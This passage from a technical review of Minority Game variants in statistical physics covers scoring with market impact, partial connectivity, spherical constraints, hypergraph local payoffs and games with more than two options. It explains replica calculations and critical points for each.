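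Their paper does not discuss Nash equilibria, but in its model the naive error makes every part-time speculator lose, so they would do better never to trade. Only speculators who trade all the time make a profit. A speculator who sits out scores its table against an A that does not include its own trade, which makes trading look better by 1 per round than it would be. Suppose a table would earn g per round, with g between 0 and 1, if the speculator's own trade had no effect on A. The speculator's score stays level only if it trades a fraction g of the time, and each trade then earns g − 1, which is negative. With g = 0.6, the speculator trades in 60% of rounds and loses 0.4 each time.

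### Agents who see only part of the crowd

In Galla's version of the game, each agent scores its strategy tables against the agents it is linked to, a random subset of the population. The learning has an energy function only if the links are mutual, because a single function can describe the learning of two agents only if each affects the other's scores equally. When the links are one-way, generating functionals still give the steady state.

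Even when links are mutual, the energy no longer equals the predictability H, and it can be negative. The replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable where this energy crosses zero. On that line, the equations reduce to the condition for the critical point of the original game, so the fickle fraction is again 0.3374 and Q is 0.772. If α is the number of patterns divided by the number of agents each agent sees, the instability begins at α = 0.72 when each agent sees 90% of the others, at 1.08 when it sees half, and at 1.35 when it sees a tiny fraction. The unpredictable phase disappears as soon as any agent's view is incomplete. Galla found H above zero for every combination of links he checked.

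The gap from equilibrium survives, because each agent's own action still counts in full in the total it uses for scoring.

### Replacing each agent's limits by one limit for all

The spherical game limits only the sum of the squares of all the agents' blends of their two tables. In *Stationary states of a spherical Minority Game with ergodicity breaking*, the loss for α between 1/2 and 2 is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}=\frac12\left(\sqrt2-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\right)^2 ,$$

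or 0.086 at α = 1, and it reaches zero at α = 1/2.

Within this range, correcting for market impact changes nothing, because the correction adds a term that depends only on the sum of the squared blends, and the agents have already reached the limit on that sum. Minimising H is therefore the same problem as minimising σ². Above α = 2, the agents keep reversing unless they correct strongly enough, and with a full correction they freeze at every α.

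In simulations with 500 agents, any positive correction cut the loss to zero below α = 1/2, where naive agents with weak initial preferences oscillate. But the paper's calculations and simulations showed no sign of the replica symmetry breaking at finite susceptibility that occurs in the original game. The gap from Nash equilibrium also loses its clear meaning, because an agent cannot change its blend without breaking the common limit unless others change theirs too.

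### Payoffs that depend on small groups

A version from July 2026 makes the payoffs themselves local. In *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs*, each agent belongs to d groups of k members, picks one side per round and plays it in all its groups. It then collects a minority payoff from each group. The derivation of the learning dynamics carries over, and naive agents descend the slope of

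$$\frac1P\sum_{\text{groups}}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\langle A_{\text{group}}^{\mu}\rangle^2 ,$$

the sum of the groups' predictabilities.

The paper's replica calculation is much less secure. It assumes that groups rarely overlap and that the transition starts from a state with Q = 0, whereas Q is 0.772 at the critical point of the standard game. It places the critical α at 2d(k − 1)/k². With d = 1, however, the groups are separate games, so the critical number of patterns can depend only on k, but the formula makes it depend on the total population as well. The paper's simulations with d = 3 did not confirm the formula either, as the loss stayed near the coin-flipping level throughout for groups of 3, 5 and 11.

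The reason is that each of the Nd/k groups has P biases, and N agents can cancel all of them only if there are at most N in total, so P can be at most k/d. With d = 3, the limit is one pattern for groups of 3, three for groups of 11 and 17 for groups of 51. A simulation in which P grows with the whole population is therefore far above the transition for small groups. Only the groups of 51 coordinated noticeably better than chance, and only at small α.

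An agent's impact is also larger in a small group, because its action is a bigger part of the total. The paper keeps naive scoring and notes that correct scoring would change the energy.

### More than two sides

Chau and colleagues study a game with more than two options, such as five or seven. The players on the least crowded option (ignoring empty ones) win one point, and everyone else loses one. In simulations with two tables per player and a record of three rounds, the loss again had a sharp minimum where the game changes from unpredictable to predictable. With five options, and so 125 possible records, the minimum was at roughly 310 players. The transition did not move when the published record listed the second least crowded option, or the most crowded one, instead of the winner.

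The replica calculation becomes much harder with more than two options, however. With two, a player's action is +1 or −1, the total is linear in the players' choices and the energy is quadratic. With more, the calculation needs a variable that equals 1 if a player chose a particular option and 0 otherwise. This variable is a polynomial in the option's label, with degree one less than the number of options, so it has degree 4 for five options. The Gaussian trick that separates the players works on squares, and Chau and colleagues expect the equations that follow from higher powers to be much harder to solve. The generating functional method has the same difficulty. Chau and colleagues therefore explain their simulations with a rougher theory, which pairs groups of players using the same table with groups whose tables always choose differently. It predicts a transition near the right place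 but gives no simple way to calculate the critical value.

The obstacle is the payoff rule, not the number of options alone. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas solved their wireless game for any number of access points, with payoffs that fall steadily as an access point gets more crowded. The number of devices at each point is then a linear sum, and the energy stays quadratic. Chau and colleagues' game pays only the players on the least crowded option, so each player's payoff depends on a comparison of all the options, which is not linear in anyone's choice.
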